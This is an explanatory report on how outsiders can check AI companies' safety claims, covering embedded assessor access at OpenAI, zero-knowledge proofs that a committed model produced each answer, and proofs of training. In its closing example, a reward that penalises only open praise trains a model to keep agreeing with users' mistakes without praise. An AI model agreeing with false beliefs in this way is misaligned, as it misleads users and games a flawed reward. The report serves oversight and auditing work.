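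Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes tighter limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and a large number of past transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish its requests and say which ones OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment. It calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's.

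Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the version before a change was an internal checkpoint, Transluce could tell the public how the released model behaved but not how much its behaviour had changed. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but argues it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

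A narrow assignment can still be useful if the company says exactly what the assessor should check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims that developers make. "We now penalise answers that take a side to please the user" would be a suitable claim if the company also named the training run, the model it produced and the date. The assessor would then know which records to request, and the public would notice if the final report did not address them.

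### Proving which model answered

Cryptographic proofs could replace some of this trust. The company first publishes a commitment, a short code C calculated from its weights W and a secret random number s:

C = commit(W, s)

Nobody can work out the weights from the code C, and the company can't later substitute other weights that match it. For each answer y to a prompt x, the company supplies a zero-knowledge proof that it knows weights matching C and that running the model with them on x produces y. The proof convinces the user of this without revealing the weights.

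Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that does this for large models. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the costs.

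| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, then good for about 16 million requests |
| Proving answers on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |
| Extra computing per GPU | About 72 times ordinary use, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

A tester who sent 300 prompts of this length would have to download about 5.6 GB of proofs and spend 85 minutes checking them. That is manageable for a safety test, but few companies would pay 72 times as much for every customer answer. They could instead prove a random 1% of answers, which would add roughly 72% to computing costs.

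Random checks can still catch frequent substitution. Suppose a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of answers, and a checker demanded proofs for 60 answers chosen at random after the provider had sent them. The chance that all 60 came from the promised model would be 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5%. This works only if the provider can't choose its random numbers afterwards to make a substituted answer fit the promised model.

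FlashProve could close the gap that Abraham and Bucknall found between published evaluations and the models people use. A company could publish the commitment for a new model, let an evaluator test that model with proofs, and later give customers proofs that match that commitment. Customers would then know they were using the weights the evaluator had tested. They would still need proof that the system prompt was the same and that no classifier had altered the answer.

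The software also requires some trust. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, to show that a slow version of the verifier accepts only valid claims. Pogorelec reports that this version agreed with the fast one on every test proof, but that the team does not promise that its paper, Lean proofs and running code all describe exactly the same system. People still have to compare them by hand.

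A platform could use similar proofs for its recommendations. In 2023 Kang and co-authors described how Twitter could commit to its ranking model and prove that a user's posts were in the order the model gave them. Such a proof could show that X applies a reply weight of 5.0. But it would cover only the posts X put into the ranking, so it would still be valid if X had removed a post at an earlier stage.

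None of these proofs shows when or why the weights changed. A company that publishes a new commitment may have retrained the model, or it may have committed to the same weights again with a new random number. FlashProve requires a new commitment after about 16 million requests even if the weights stay the same.

### Proving how a company trained the model

A company can make a stronger claim with a proof of training. It commits to the starting weights, training data, training program and final weights, then proves that running the program on the data turns the starting weights into the final ones. Waiwitlikhit and co-authors built such a system in 2024 for image classifiers and simple recommenders. Once the commitments are public, an auditor can ask about the secret data, such as whether it contains a certain picture, and receive an answer with a proof that it is correct.

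The computation adds up quickly, because the company has to prove every step of training. In 2024 Abbaszadeh and co-authors needed about 15 minutes to prove a single step for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and Llama 4 Maverick is 40,000 times as large as that image model. Checking the finished proof takes a fraction of a second.

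In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a method that takes less computation, which they call proof of training data. The company saves checkpoints as it trains and gives them, with the data, to a trusted verifier. The verifier repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training and checks that each one reaches the next checkpoint. The verifier can also check what data was used, because models are briefly unusually good at predicting examples they were recently trained on. If the company claims to have trained on certain conversations between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should predict them noticeably better than similar conversations it wasn't trained on. The verifier has to see the data, so this method protects the company's secrets less well than a zero-knowledge proof.

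Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the reward measures what the company says it measures. Suppose a company announces that it now penalises flattery, and proves that it trained its model with this reward:

reward = user rating − 0.5 × flattery score

The flattery score comes from a classifier that detects open praise, such as "what a brilliant question", but not agreement with a user's mistakes. A user asks the model to confirm a false belief, and the model has three candidate answers.

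| Answer | User rating | Flattery score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politely corrects the user | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Agrees and praises the user | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Agrees without praise | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

Training would favour the third answer, so the model would learn to stop praising users and keep agreeing with them. The company could prove that it had calculated every reward correctly, used exactly the data it committed to and deployed the resulting weights. To discover the problem, someone would have to calculate the reward for examples like these and judge whether the classifier measured flattery as the announcement described it.
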